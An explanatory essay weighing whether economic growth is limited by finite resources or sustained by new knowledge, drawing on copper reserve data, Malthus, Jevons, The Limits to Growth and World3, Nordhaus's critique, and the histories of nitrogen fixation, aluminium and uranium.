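# Is Economic Growth Limited by Resources or by Ideas?

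## What the question means

Economic growth is a lasting rise in how much an economy produces per person. Production needs land, minerals, fuel and somewhere to put the waste, all of which are limited. Some economists and natural scientists conclude that growth must slow and eventually stop. Others answer that a mineral or a fuel becomes useful only when people learn what to do with it. They think growth can continue as long as people keep finding new ideas, so they worry about a shortage of ideas rather than of resources.

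Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. A geologist, a mining company and an economist can give very different figures for how much copper the world has and all be right.

### Output per person and compounding

Output per person is the inflation-adjusted value of what an economy produces, usually over a year, divided by its population. It is an average, so it does not show who gets the income. It also values things at what buyers pay for them, so it leaves out clean air, which nobody pays for.

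Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2.0% a year since the late nineteenth century, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones shows in his lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). This growth compounds, because each year's increase applies to a total that includes all the earlier ones. Over a century, income growing at 2% a year multiplies by about 7.2. At 1% the multiple is 2.7, and at 3% it is 19.

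In Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Compound Rates of Growth*, the economist Paul Romer estimates how many years income takes to double by dividing 72 by the annual percentage growth rate. India's income per person grew by 1.8% a year between 1950 and 1975, a rate that doubles income in 40 years. China's grew by almost 6% a year over the next 25 years, fast enough to double in 12.

People who worry about resources reason that if every dollar of output needed a fixed quantity of metal, a 7.2-fold rise in output per person would take 7.2 times as much metal per person, and total use would rise further if the population grew. After a thousand years of 2% growth, each person would need about 400 million times as much metal, which no planet could supply. People on the other side accept this arithmetic but reject the assumption that the amount of metal needed per dollar of output is fixed.

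### Inputs, technology and substitutes

A production function is a rule that links what goes into production to what comes out. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work, writes it in its most general form:

Y = F(A, X)

Here Y is output, X is the list of inputs (workers, machines, land, barrels of oil) and A is the level of technology, meaning knowledge about how to use those inputs. For a bakery, X is the bakers, ovens, flour and gas, A is the recipes and know-how, and Y is loaves. If the owner opens an identical second bakery, X doubles and so does the number of loaves. If the bakers instead learn a method that wastes less dough, A rises, and the same inputs yield more bread.

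Statisticians cannot measure A directly, so they calculate it as a remainder. Suppose the bakery's output rises by 3% in a year in which it uses 2% more of every input. The extra inputs account for 2 percentage points of the rise. The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour, capital and materials do not explain. Economists usually measure technology this way, but the remainder also includes errors in the data and the effects of any input that the statisticians left out, such as a river where a factory dumps its waste for free.

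A and X also differ in whether they are rival. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread or an hour of a surgeon's time. It is nonrival if any number of people can use it at once, as with the recipe for the loaf. Jones gives one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. Minerals, salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, save children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. The sugar is rival, but the formula is nonrival because using it to treat one child leaves just as much of it for the next. Romer built a theory of growth on this difference. Nonrival ideas are not always free to use, since a patent can keep people from using them, and they can also be forgotten. Jones points out that people lost the Roman method of making concrete and may have to reinvent what they forget.

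How much a shortage of one input matters depends on how well other inputs can replace it. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1% and output stays the same. If butter doubles in price relative to margarine, bakers cut their ratio of butter to margarine by 75% at an elasticity of 2, but by only about 29% at an elasticity of 0.5. For left and right shoes the elasticity is close to zero, because extra left shoes can't replace a missing right one.

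If the elasticity of substitution between two inputs stays above 1, producers could in principle do without the scarce input. If it stays below 1, production needs both, and a fixed amount of either input caps output no matter how much of the other people accumulate. At exactly 1, production still needs some of each, but enough of one input can make up for less and less of the other.

Real materials rarely have a single elasticity for all their uses. The US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheet *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) lists aluminium as a substitute for copper in power cables, optical fibre in telecommunications and plastics in water pipes. Aluminium conducts only 61% as well as copper, so an aluminium cable needs 1.5 to 2 times the cross-section, according to *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025). The extra thickness matters a good deal inside a compact machine but hardly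 at all on an overhead line, where aluminium's lower weight is an advantage. Knowledge can also change how replaceable a material is, as it did when the invention of optical fibre provided a substitute for copper in telecommunications.

### Reserves and the example of copper

Most of the copper in the Earth's crust is scattered through ordinary rock at concentrations too low to be worth mining. Geologists call the concentrations from which extraction is, or might become, economically feasible "resources". "Reserves" are the part of these resources that companies could extract profitably with known methods at current prices.

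The standard reference, the USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*, uses copper to show how reserves change. In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Mines have since produced about 712 million tonnes, two and a half times that amount. Yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tonnes, 3.5 times the 1970 figure, so companies must have added about 1.4 billion tonnes to reserves. Estimates of total resources also grew, from 1.6 billion tonnes in 1970 to 5 billion in the agency's most recent assessment. Of that, 3.5 billion tonnes are in deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not yet found. The USGS's *Assessment of Undiscovered Copper Resources of the World, 2015* counts only two types of deposit in the 3.5 billion.

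The explanation is that reserves are what the USGS calls a "working inventory", whose size depends on drilling costs, taxes, prices and demand as well as on geology. A company has little reason to pay for drilling to prove ore that it will not dig for sixty years. The International Copper Study Group's *Long Term Availability of Copper* reports that since 1960 the world has always had, on average, 38 years of reserves. Anyone who treated that number as a countdown in 1960 would have predicted that copper would run out in the late 1990s.

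The geologists Stephen Kesler and Bruce Wilkinson produced a larger estimate by modelling how copper deposits migrate through the full thickness of the crust, about 50 km, whereas the usual methods cover only about the top kilometre. The University Record's *Nonrenewable copper resources growing scarce* reports that they estimated the copper within 3.3 km of the surface, the likely limit of future mining, would last 5,500 years, which Kesler regarded as alarmingly short. Philibert and Arndt put the quantity at 89 billion tonnes and doubt that anyone will ever mine it all, because prospectors would find only a small fraction of the deep deposits and costs rise steeply with depth.

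The table compares these quantities with mine output in 2025, which was 23 million tonnes. One column gives the number of years the quantities would last if output stayed at that level, and the other gives the number if output grew by 2% a year. Neither accounts for recycling.

| Copper in the ground | Million tonnes | Years at 2025 output | Years if output grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves (Flanagan) | 980 | 43 | 31 |
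| Identified resources (Flanagan) | 1,500 | 65 | 42 |
| Identified and undiscovered resources (Flanagan) | 5,000 | 217 | 85 |
| Deposits above 3.3 km (Philibert and Arndt) | 89,000 | 3,900 | 220 |

If consumption grows by 2% a year, even the largest figure shrinks to a couple of centuries. That rate is a reasonable assumption, since Philibert and Arndt report that most analyses have annual consumption doubling by 2050, which is somewhat faster.

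The copper record shows that dividing reserves by yearly use does not predict when a metal will run out. It also shows that people increased the usable supply of a finite metal for more than half a century while mining it. It is weaker evidence about why that happened, because reserves respond to the real price, meaning the price corrected for general inflation, as well as to knowledge. (Some economists prefer the time price, the hours an average worker must work to buy the good.) Copper cost around $2,000 a tonne in the 1990s and now sells for $8,000 to $11,000. Philibert and Arndt estimate that the real price roughly doubled. A higher price increases reserves by making poorer rock profitable to mine, even if nobody has learned anything new.

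Copper ore has also become poorer. In 1930 the average ore contained 1.7% copper, and a tonne of refined metal took about 70 gigajoules of energy to produce. By 2010 the ore contained 0.7% copper and a tonne took 69 gigajoules. Philibert and Arndt conclude that better technology made up for the decline in ore quality, and over the full eighty years it did. But their figures also show that a tonne took only 53 gigajoules in 1970, the year the USGS comparison begins. Between then and 2010 the energy per tonne rose by about 30%, so technology did not fully make up for the poorer ore over those four decades.

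The reserve figures are less precise than they look. The USGS compiles them from governments, companies and trade journals rather than measuring reserves itself, and it sometimes repeats an old national figure for years because nothing newer exists. Its figure for Australia's copper reserves is 100 million tonnes, of which only 27 million meet the mining industry's own reporting code. A gap of that size would not overturn the comparison with 1970, but it is a reason to treat "3.5 times" as approximate. A good record for one metal also does not guarantee the same for the next fifty years, or for other materials. Mining companies have greatly increased their spending on exploration, but they are finding fewer new metal deposits.

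### Finite stock, finite supply, finite value

"Resources are finite" can mean that the physical stock, the usable supply, or the value people can produce is finite. Much of the dispute comes from treating these three claims as one.

Nobody seriously disputes that the physical stock of resources is finite. Philibert and Arndt call this "obviously correct" but add that exhaustion of copper "is not in sight".

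Usable supply is what people can get at a cost they will accept, and it can change greatly while the stock stays the same. In the early 1880s aluminium was sold by the troy ounce, reportedly at a higher retail price than silver, according to the USGS's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013). In 1886 inventors applied for patents on a way of extracting it with electricity. By 1895 American producers were making a million pounds a year, and in the early 1900s they held the price down to compete with copper for electrical work. The amount of aluminium in the crust had not changed. In 1933 the economist Erich Zimmermann defined resources as "the environment in the service of man", as quoted by Melles, Sosna and Jehlička (2026) in *Resources*. By this definition, resources depend on what people want and what they know how to do.

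A finite stock caps the tonnes of copper in use at any one moment, but total use over time can exceed the stock because people can recycle copper repeatedly with no loss of performance. About a third of the copper used in 2023 came from scrap. Usable supply can also run short while plenty of copper remains in the ground. Philibert and Arndt think the real danger is that mining will not expand fast enough, which would limit the metal available each year even if the stock were endless.

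The strongest claim is that the value people can produce is finite, and it does not follow from a limit on tonnes of material. Output is the quantity of things multiplied by what each is worth, and the worth of a material depends on what people can make from it. A textbook chapter by Jones gives the example of sand, which was good for beaches and glass until someone worked out how to turn it into computer chips. Romer paid $1,000 per million transistors of computer memory in 1985 and less than $10 in 2005. On such grounds, he argues in *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth* that unlimited growth is possible with finite resources. The examples show that value per tonne can rise enormously, but not that it can rise for ever, since a hundredfold gain is compatible with a ceiling at a thousandfold.

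The real disagreement is about whether knowledge can enlarge the usable supply of a resource. It plainly has for copper and aluminium, but it is much less clear whether it can keep doing so without limit, or whether it can do so for things that have no price. When copper runs short, its price rises, which rewards whoever finds more copper or a way to use less. The buildup of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere brings no such reward unless governments create one. It is also uncertain whether new knowledge will keep coming. Using an idea does not wear it out, but finding the next one takes people, time and money, all of which are rival.

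## The case that resources limit growth

A resource can limit growth without running out. In the oldest version of the argument, that resource is farmland, which is fixed in amount while the number of people living on it can grow.

The English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population grows geometrically if nothing checks it (1, 2, 4, 8), while food grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4), so food must fall behind. Economists now usually replace his assumption about food with diminishing returns, meaning that each extra worker on the same land adds less food than the one before.

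### Malthus and the price of land

A simple version of the model has one equation:

y = A(T/L)^b

Here y is output per person, A is technology, T is the fixed amount of land and L is population. The exponent b lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly crowding lowers output per person. Malthus's other assumption is that population grows when y is above subsistence, the income at which births just replace deaths, and shrinks when y is below it. Writing s for subsistence, population settles where A(T/L)^b = s, which gives

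L = T(A/s)^(1/b)

Technology appears in this expression for population, but income ends up at s whatever A is.

Suppose b = 1/2 and a valley has 100 fields and 100 people. Each person produces one tonne of grain a year, just enough to keep the population steady. A better plough then doubles A. Output per person rises to 2 tonnes, and families raise more children. When the population reaches 200, output per person is down to 1.41 tonnes, and at 400 it is back to 1. The valley now has four times as many people and four times as much grain, so nobody eats better than before. If a plague then kills half of the 400, output per person rises to 1.41 tonnes and falls back to 1 as the population recovers.

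The trap holds only while technology improves slowly. If technology, A, grows steadily, population must grow 1/b times as fast to keep income per person from rising. With b = 1/2 and technology improving by 0.1% a year, population growth of 0.2% a year is enough. If technology improves by 2% a year, population has to grow by 4% a year, doubling every 18 years.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested whether societies between the years 1 and 1500 behaved as the model predicts. They needed a measure of technology that did not depend on population at the time, because large populations may produce more inventions. They used the number of years since people in each present-day country had taken up farming, since early farmers gained a head start in writing, metalworking and transport. Across 147 countries, a 1% longer farming history was associated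 with a 1.09% higher population density in 1500, and 1% more productive land was associated with a 0.58% higher density.

An early start to farming and a dense population could still have had a common cause. Ashraf and Galor therefore looked only at differences in farming history that were due to the wild plants and animals available for domestication in prehistoric times. In the 96 countries with the data for this, the estimated effect on density rose to 2.08%.

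Ashraf and Galor had income data for 1500 on only 31 countries. In those countries, a farming history 1% longer raised density by 1.34% and income per person by 0.16%, and the income effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits Malthus, but less securely than the density result. The margin of error on the income estimate runs from about −0.1% to 0.4%, so better technology may have made people somewhat richer. The income figures are also estimates, made by the economic historian Angus Maddison for societies that kept no national accounts. If Maddison had filled gaps by assuming that early societies were poor, the test would be circular. He denied doing so, and Ashraf and Galor's results held when they checked for the problem.

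Income per person has risen about tenfold in the past two centuries. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) explains this rise in two steps. First, technology improved so fast that population growth absorbed only part of the extra output. Then birth rates fell as people became richer, which broke the link between income and population that Malthus's argument relied on. But a fixed resource still has diminishing returns, and later writers argued from this that resources limit growth, without assuming that population grows with income.

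### Jevons and the price of coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons warned that coal, the fuel of Britain's factories, would become more expensive. He did not expect it to run out, and in the preface to the second edition he called the mines "literally inexhaustible" because nobody could get to the bottom of them. But miners take the easiest coal first and must then dig deeper, so each ton takes more labour and machinery to raise, and the price rises. Britain would face these rising costs while other countries were industrialising.

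Jevons thought that burning coal more efficiently, the obvious remedy, would make matters worse. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically meant using less of it (quoted in Clark and Foster 2001, *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*). Greater efficiency makes steam power cheaper, which leads to more industry.

Suppose an engine burns 10 tons of coal a week to pump out a mine, and a better engine does the same work with 5. Pumping costs less, so owners drain deeper mines, and factories that could not afford steam power start to buy engines. If the total work done by steam doubles, coal use returns to its original level. If the work triples, coal use is 50% higher than before. Greater efficiency therefore raises total fuel use only when a 1% fall in the cost of the work increases demand for it by more than 1%.

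Demand is most likely to respond that strongly when a technology is new and has many untried uses, as steam had in 1865. It responds much less when people already have nearly as much as they want, as with heating a room that is already warm. *Quotes, data and comments*, a collection of extracts from Jevons's book, includes his warning that improved engines cost more to buy and maintain. The cost of steam power therefore falls by less than the fuel saving suggests, which weakens the effect. His claim is best read as a tendency that depends on demand, and he introduced it with the words "as a rule". The economist John Maynard Keynes, whom Clark and Foster also quote, judged in 1936 that the argument about coal had been "over-strained and exaggerated".

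### How growing use shortens the life of a stock

A century after Jevons, *The Limits to Growth* (1972) extended the argument from coal to the whole world economy. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists. The book sold 10 million copies, according to Hayes's "Computation and the Human Predicament" in *American Scientist*.

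Much of the book's force comes from a short calculation. Suppose a stock would last s years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate r. After t years, annual use is e^(rt) times today's, and the total used so far is (e^(rt) − 1)/r years' worth at today's rate. Setting that total equal to s and solving for t gives the lifetime of the stock:

t = ln(rs + 1)/r

If consumption grows 3% a year, a stock that would last 100 years at today's rate of use runs out in ln(0.03 × 100 + 1) / 0.03, or about 46 years. A stock five times as large lasts about 92 years, only twice as long.

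| Stock, in years at today's use | Lifetime if use grows 1% a year | Lifetime if use grows 3% a year | Lifetime if use grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 46 | 36 |
| 200 | 110 | 65 | 48 |
| 500 | 179 | 92 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 114 | 79 |

Meadows and colleagues applied the formula to 19 minerals and fuels. Known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use kept growing by 2.6% a year, they would have lasted only 95 years, and reserves five times as large would have lasted 154. For copper, the corresponding figures were 36, 21 and 48 years. So as long as use keeps growing, an error in estimating reserves changes how long they last by less than one might expect.

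The arithmetic is correct, but it is based on a fixed stock and on use growing at a constant rate until the stock runs out. USGS records show that copper reserves grew while companies mined them. If a stock would last 100 years at current use, and use fell by 1% a year instead of rising, the stock would never quite run out.

The MIT team knew that the formula was crude. They built a separate model of chromium in which miners improve their methods, prices respond to costs, and buyers economise or switch to other metals. In that model, chromium lasted 125 years, and doubling the 1970 reserves added only 20 more. The price stayed low for decades because better mining methods made up for poorer ore, and then it rose very fast. If real prices behave like that, a low price is little evidence that a resource will remain plentiful.

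### World3

The main model, World3, follows five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, who later become parents. More factories produce more output, some of which goes into building factories. Population growth slows when people die, and capital growth slows when machines wear out.

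About a hundred causal links connect these quantities. Each unit of industrial output uses up resources, and as the stock shrinks, mining each tonne requires more capital. This is a general form of Jevons's problem of deepening coal seams. Industry and farming release long-lived pollutants such as lead and pesticides, which reduce harvests and shorten lives. When food per person falls, more capital goes into farming, leaving less for industry.

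In World3, growth overshoots its limits because people respond to them late. If they responded to every limit as they approached it, growth could level off smoothly. Some of the delays are biological. A newborn takes about fifteen years to become a parent, and a population can keep growing for as long as 70 years after average fertility drops below the replacement level. Some cancers appear 20 years after exposure to their cause. *The Limits to Growth* also reports a simulation of the insecticide DDT. If the world phased it out between 1970 and 2000, the amount in fish would keep rising for more than ten years and would not return to its 1970 level until 1995. The faster an economy grows, the further it grows past a limit during such a delay.

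For the "standard run" the team assumed no great change in values or policies and enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Industrial output grows well past 1970, and mines absorb more and more capital. Eventually investment can't replace machines as fast as they wear out, and industry collapses. Farming collapses too, since by then it depends on fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Population keeps rising for a while and then falls as food and health care run short.

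Doubling the resource stock produces a different collapse. Industry grows for a few more years and reaches a larger size, at which it releases pollutants faster than nature can break them down. The death rate rises abruptly from pollution and lack of food, and the extra resources are largely gone by then anyway. The lifetime formula suggests why the doubling buys so little time. If use grows by 4% a year, a 250-year stock lasts 60 years and a 500-year stock lasts 76. (Use in World3 does not grow at a constant rate, so these figures are only a guide.)

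The team then removed one limit after another. For another run in *The Limits to Growth*, they held population constant from 1975, but a collapse still occurred because capital kept growing on its own.

| Change from the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Constant population from 1975 | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts new material per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
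| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same resource and pollution measures, with crop yields doubled | Pollution |
| The same resource and pollution measures, with perfect birth control | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these measures except constant population | Land erosion, resource depletion and pollution together |

Some runs avoid collapse. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), which analyses all twelve scenarios, finds that this happens only if the whole world stabilises population, capital and pollution together. Meadows and colleagues concluded that technology alone cannot prevent a collapse if population and capital keep growing.

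*The Limits to Growth* says that none of its model runs is a prediction. But it also says that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", which is hard to read as anything but a prediction. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) found that later data fitted several of the scenarios closely, but many of the scenarios' paths separate clearly only after 2020.

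The pollution results rest on particularly thin evidence. The team had almost no global data on how pollution affects life expectancy, so they used their judgement to draw a curve in which pollution does almost no harm at ten times the 1970 level and a great deal at a hundred times. They reported that the other curves they tried produced the same overall pattern of growth and collapse.

### Prices and continuing progress

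In *World dynamics*, the economist William Nordhaus (1973) attacked an earlier model by Jay Forrester, the MIT professor on whose work the team had built World3. Ugo Bardi, who defends World3, agrees that the criticism was aimed at both models. *Models of doom*, published the same year by Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex, is longer than the book it criticises, and Hayes considers it the most carefully argued rebuttal. The central objection was that World3 leaves out how prices lead people to use substitutes and how technology keeps improving, both of which have held off scarcity in the past.

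World3 combines all minerals and fuels into a single "nonrenewable resource", which becomes more expensive to mine as it runs down. Because the model does not distinguish copper from aluminium, it cannot represent a switch to aluminium when copper becomes expensive. The chromium model did allow such switching.

The World3 runs include technology only as a set of one-time improvements. In 1975, for example, pollution per unit of output drops to a quarter of its previous level and stays there. World industrial output was growing by about 7% a year in the 1960s. At that rate it quadruples in 20 years, which brings total pollution back to where it began. If pollution per unit of output fell by 7% every year, total pollution would hold roughly steady for as long as the improvement lasted. Exponential growth eventually cancels out any single gain, however large, so the collapses in the table are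 weak evidence about what happens when technology keeps improving.

Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, used a small model to show how much depends on this assumption. Output depends on technology A, labour L, capital K, resources R and land T:

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.2 × R^0.1 × T^0.1

Population grows by 1% a year, land is fixed, capital grows in step with output, and each year people use 0.5% of the resources that remain. Without technical progress, output per person falls by about 0.3% a year, or by roughly a quarter over a century. To stop the decline, A has to grow fast enough to offset the fixed land and the shrinking supply of resources:

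0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

In rich countries, total factor productivity had historically grown by 1% to 2% a year. At 1%, output per person in Nordhaus's model rises about two and a half times in a century. Changing a single number in the model by less than one percentage point is enough to turn decline into growth, although the World3 team had argued that the structure of their feedback loops mattered more than the exact numbers.

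Meadows and colleagues had already given part of their answer in 1972, when they wrote that they did not expect technology to improve without limit at a constant cost. To raise world food production by 34% between 1951 and 1966, farmers increased their annual spending on tractors by 63% and on nitrate fertiliser by 146%, and used 300% more pesticides. In one American city, planners expected to pay $50,000 to cut sulphur dioxide by 5%, $7.5 million to cut it by 42%, and $26 million to cut it by 48%, though these sums also paid for cuts in soot and dust. Such figures show that each step cost more than the last with the methods available at the time. Nordhaus's objection depends on how quickly new methods bring costs down, which these figures do not measure.

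The rest of the answer is that a new technology takes years to develop and spread, while growth continues. Once people have overcome one limit, a larger economy reaches the next one sooner, with less time to respond. This is a stronger reply, because even a high average rate of progress does not guarantee that the right invention will arrive in time to prevent the damage. But it establishes only a risk of overshoot, and the team had claimed that growth would certainly end.

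Nordhaus's own result also depends on the favourable assumption that the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. If the elasticity is below 1 and nobody finds ways to use the resource more sparingly, output must eventually shrink as fast as the resource does. Nordhaus accepted this, and added that even a perfect price system would not help, because prices only signal scarcity. The economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly argued from the physics of entropy that substitution must have such limits.

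The same difficulty arises with a sink, a part of nature that absorbs waste. Suppose each unit of output releases v tonnes of a pollutant, nature removes a fraction α of the accumulated amount each year, and disaster follows if the accumulation passes P*. The highest output that people can sustain is then

Y* = αP*/v

Nordhaus illustrated this with carbon dioxide, on the assumption that doubling its concentration would be catastrophic. Doubling it would add 600 billion tonnes of carbon to the air. With a residence time of about 120 years, nature would then remove 5 billion tonnes a year. Since about two-thirds of emissions stayed in the atmosphere at first, the world could emit 7.5 billion tonnes a year, only a quarter more than it was emitting in 1992. Nordhaus stressed that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic. If they did hold, only technology that lowered v, the emissions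 per unit of output, would raise the output that the world could sustain. Halving v would double that output.

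## The case that knowledge creates resources

Nordhaus answered World3 with a model in which technology gets more out of a fixed list of inputs. Other writers go further and argue that technology also determines what is on the list. They reason that a material becomes a resource only when people know a use for it and a way to get it, that people can discover new uses and new ways, that shortages give them a reason to look, and that nothing forces the discoveries to stop. If they are right, the supply of resources can keep growing even though the planet's contents stay the same.

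The history of technology strongly supports the claim that knowledge creates resources. Showing that it can do so forever requires a separate argument, and the best-known defender of that view offered a weak one.

### Resources as uses

In *World Resources and Industries* (1933, revised in 1951), Zimmermann defined a resource as a function, a job that some substance does for somebody. *Resourceship*, Bradley's (2007) history of economic thinking about minerals, quotes his description of the Earth before people: it had fertile soil, waterfalls, coal beds and oil pools, "but there were no resources". Zimmermann called such matter "neutral stuff".

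A natural material becomes a resource when people want something it can provide, know how to use it and can reach it. A coal seam under an English field in 1800 was valuable because people had steam engines to burn the coal, pumps to keep the mine dry, canals to carry the coal away and laws that settled who owned the seam. Without the pumps or canals, the same coal would have been worth much less.

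Hill (1990) argues in *Resources, Resistances, and Economic Growth* that new technology can turn "resistances", or things that get in people's way, into resources. Salt makers drilling for brine in Pennsylvania in the early nineteenth century sometimes struck oil, which spoiled the well. By the 1860s people were drilling for oil because they had learned to refine it into kerosene for lamps.

People also need institutions that let them act on what they know. Zimmermann thought laws, political attitudes and government policies helped determine which oil fields people developed, and that war and civil strife shrink a society's resources. In a shorter essay on *Resourceship*, Bradley draws a free-market lesson from this, and lists nationalisation, taxation and price controls alongside war as things that reduce supply.

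Thomas DeGregori, an economist who built on Zimmermann's work, restated the theory in 1987. He described resources as "a set of capabilities" and pointed out that civilisation's stock of them had grown as people used it. He thought people would exhaust their resources if they exhausted their creative imagination. He also called resources "finite but unbounded", a phrase mathematicians use for the surface of a globe, which has a limited area but no edge.

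### Nitrogen, aluminium and uranium

Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air. Every crop needs it, but plants can't use the gas because its atoms are bonded too tightly in pairs. Farmers once relied on manure, on crops such as clover whose root bacteria can split the pairs, and, from the nineteenth century, on sodium nitrate from Chile's Atacama desert. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the nitrate would run out within decades, and that wheat harvests would then fall short unless chemists learned to take nitrogen from the air.

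In Germany in 1909, Fritz Haber made ammonia, the starting point for fertiliser, by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over a metal catalyst at high temperature and very high pressure. Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF turned this into an industrial process, and the first plant opened in 1913 with an output of about 30 tonnes a day. The industry now captures about 150 million tonnes of nitrogen a year from the air, and farmers use the fertiliser to grow food for perhaps 40% to 50% of the world's people. The air holds about 3.9 million billion tonnes of nitrogen, enough to last 26 million years at the present rate even if soil bacteria returned none of it.

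Making ammonia also takes hydrogen and energy, and producers get both mainly from natural gas and coal. The philosopher Ernest Partridge therefore objects in *Perilous Optimism* that modern farming depends on fossil fuels, so that "industrial man eats petroleum". This is largely right about present farming, but it is less convincing as evidence of a limit, because hydrogen can also come from water. A Norwegian company was making ammonia that way with hydroelectric power by the end of the 1920s, though the method usually costs more.

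Aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust, at about 8% by weight, but it binds to oxygen so strongly that for decades chemists could separate the two only with expensive reagents. In 1884 builders topped the Washington Monument with a 2.8-kilogram aluminium pyramid, one of the largest pieces anyone had cast. Two years later Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France patented an electrical method that they had found independently. They dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and used an electric current to extract the metal. Hall's company charged nearly $5 a pound in 1888 and less than 80 cents in 1893. The world's smelters now make more than 70 million tonnes a year.

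As with ammonia, a discovery made aluminium plentiful for anyone with enough energy. A tonne takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, more than an average American home uses in a year. Smelters were already using synthetic cryolite by the time miners exhausted the only large natural deposit, in Greenland, in the 1980s.

The value of uranium changed even more abruptly. The chemist Martin Klaproth identified it in 1789, and for most of the next 150 years its main use was to colour glass and pottery glazes. In the early twentieth century companies mined uranium ore for its radium, about one gram for every three tonnes of uranium, and discarded much of the uranium. Then in December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium atoms were splitting and releasing energy. Four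 years later physicists had a reactor running in Chicago. Because people now knew what uranium could do, the American bomb project was recovering it from waste heaps at Colorado mills that had processed the ore for vanadium.

In an ordinary power reactor, a kilogram of natural uranium now gives as much heat as 15 to 20 tonnes of coal, even though the reactor splits less than 1% of the atoms. Breeder reactors convert much of the rest into fuel and could get at least fifty times as much energy from each kilogram. An American breeder first produced electricity in 1951, yet few exist today, largely because mining more uranium is cheaper than building them. Knowing how to extract more from a resource adds to the usable supply only if doing so is worth the cost.

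Uranium also complicates Bradley's lesson about institutions. He is right that state control can keep a resource in the ground, but it can also create one that no private investor would have paid for at the time. A private company developed ammonia synthesis for profit, whereas governments paid for the first reactors and built them for war.

### The end of Chilean nitrate

New knowledge can turn a resource back into neutral stuff. In 1913 Chile exported about 2.7 million tonnes of nitrate and supplied more than half the world's commercial nitrogen. Export duties on nitrate had provided around half the government's revenue for decades. Synthetic ammonia undercut the trade in the 1920s, and exports collapsed when the Depression arrived. Companies closed their works, and whole desert towns emptied.

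Crookes had expected the world to run out of nitrate. Instead, demand collapsed while a great deal of it was still in the ground, and companies still mine some today, partly for the iodine that comes with it. Farmers elsewhere got cheaper fertiliser, but Chile lost its main source of income. A country that depends on selling one mineral can be in more danger from a discovery abroad than from running out of the mineral. Zimmermann allowed for such cases when he wrote that progress brings a net gain but "seldom a pure gain".

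### Simon's argument from shortage

Zimmermann explained what a resource is, but not why new ones should appear when people need them. The American economist Julian Simon tried to explain this in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to people and their ingenuity. Simon is also known for winning a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich about the prices of five metals.

Simon describes the process in *When Will We Run Out of Oil?*, a chapter of the 1996 edition. Growing population and income increase demand, which raises the price. The higher price leads people to look for new deposits, better methods of extraction, substitutes and ways of using less. Eventually they find something that leaves everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened. In one of his examples, whale oil and candles were too expensive for most people to use for lighting. Better refining and transport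 then cut the price of kerosene from 58 to 26 cents a gallon between 1865 and 1870, and the middle class could afford light in the evening.

Price theory alone does not explain why a shortage should leave people better off than before. Suppose a metal sells for $100 a tonne and growing demand pushes the price to $150. It now pays to open a mine with costs of $140 a tonne, or to recycle scrap for $120. Both relieve the shortage, but neither brings the price back to $100. Somebody would have to find a method that costs less than $100, and such a method would have been profitable before the shortage as well. Simon's conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, that shortages make people search harder and that they often find more than they needed. This is plausible and may well be typical, but only the historical record can support it, because it is a claim about what people tend to discover.

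Of the three discoveries, nitrogen fits his account best, since fear of a shortage drew chemists to the problem. Hall and Héroult were seeking profit by making an expensive metal cheap, not responding to depletion. Hahn and Strassmann were doing basic research and had no shortage in mind. Knowledge created a resource each time, but shortage prompted only one of the discoveries, so a society that waits for high prices before doing research would miss some of the most valuable discoveries.

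New knowledge can also take a long time to relieve a shortage. Simon's early example is the English iron industry, which used so much charcoal that in the 1580s Parliament restricted the cutting of wood for ironmaking. He credits the shortage with leading people to smelt iron with coal instead. But Abraham Darby was the first to do this successfully, in 1709, using coke made from coal, and most English ironmakers kept using charcoal until well into the second half of the eighteenth century. Even if the shortage caused the switch, the switch came more than a hundred years later.

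In *The Grand Theory*, another chapter of the 1996 edition, Simon also gives a deeper reason to expect success. He argues that people have evolved customs and institutions, such as markets, schools and laboratories, that create more than they use up. If they had not, "we would not still be here". But every surviving society can say this, including one that is about to fail. Partridge illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's story of a bird that grows more confident each morning the farmer feeds it, until he comes with an axe.

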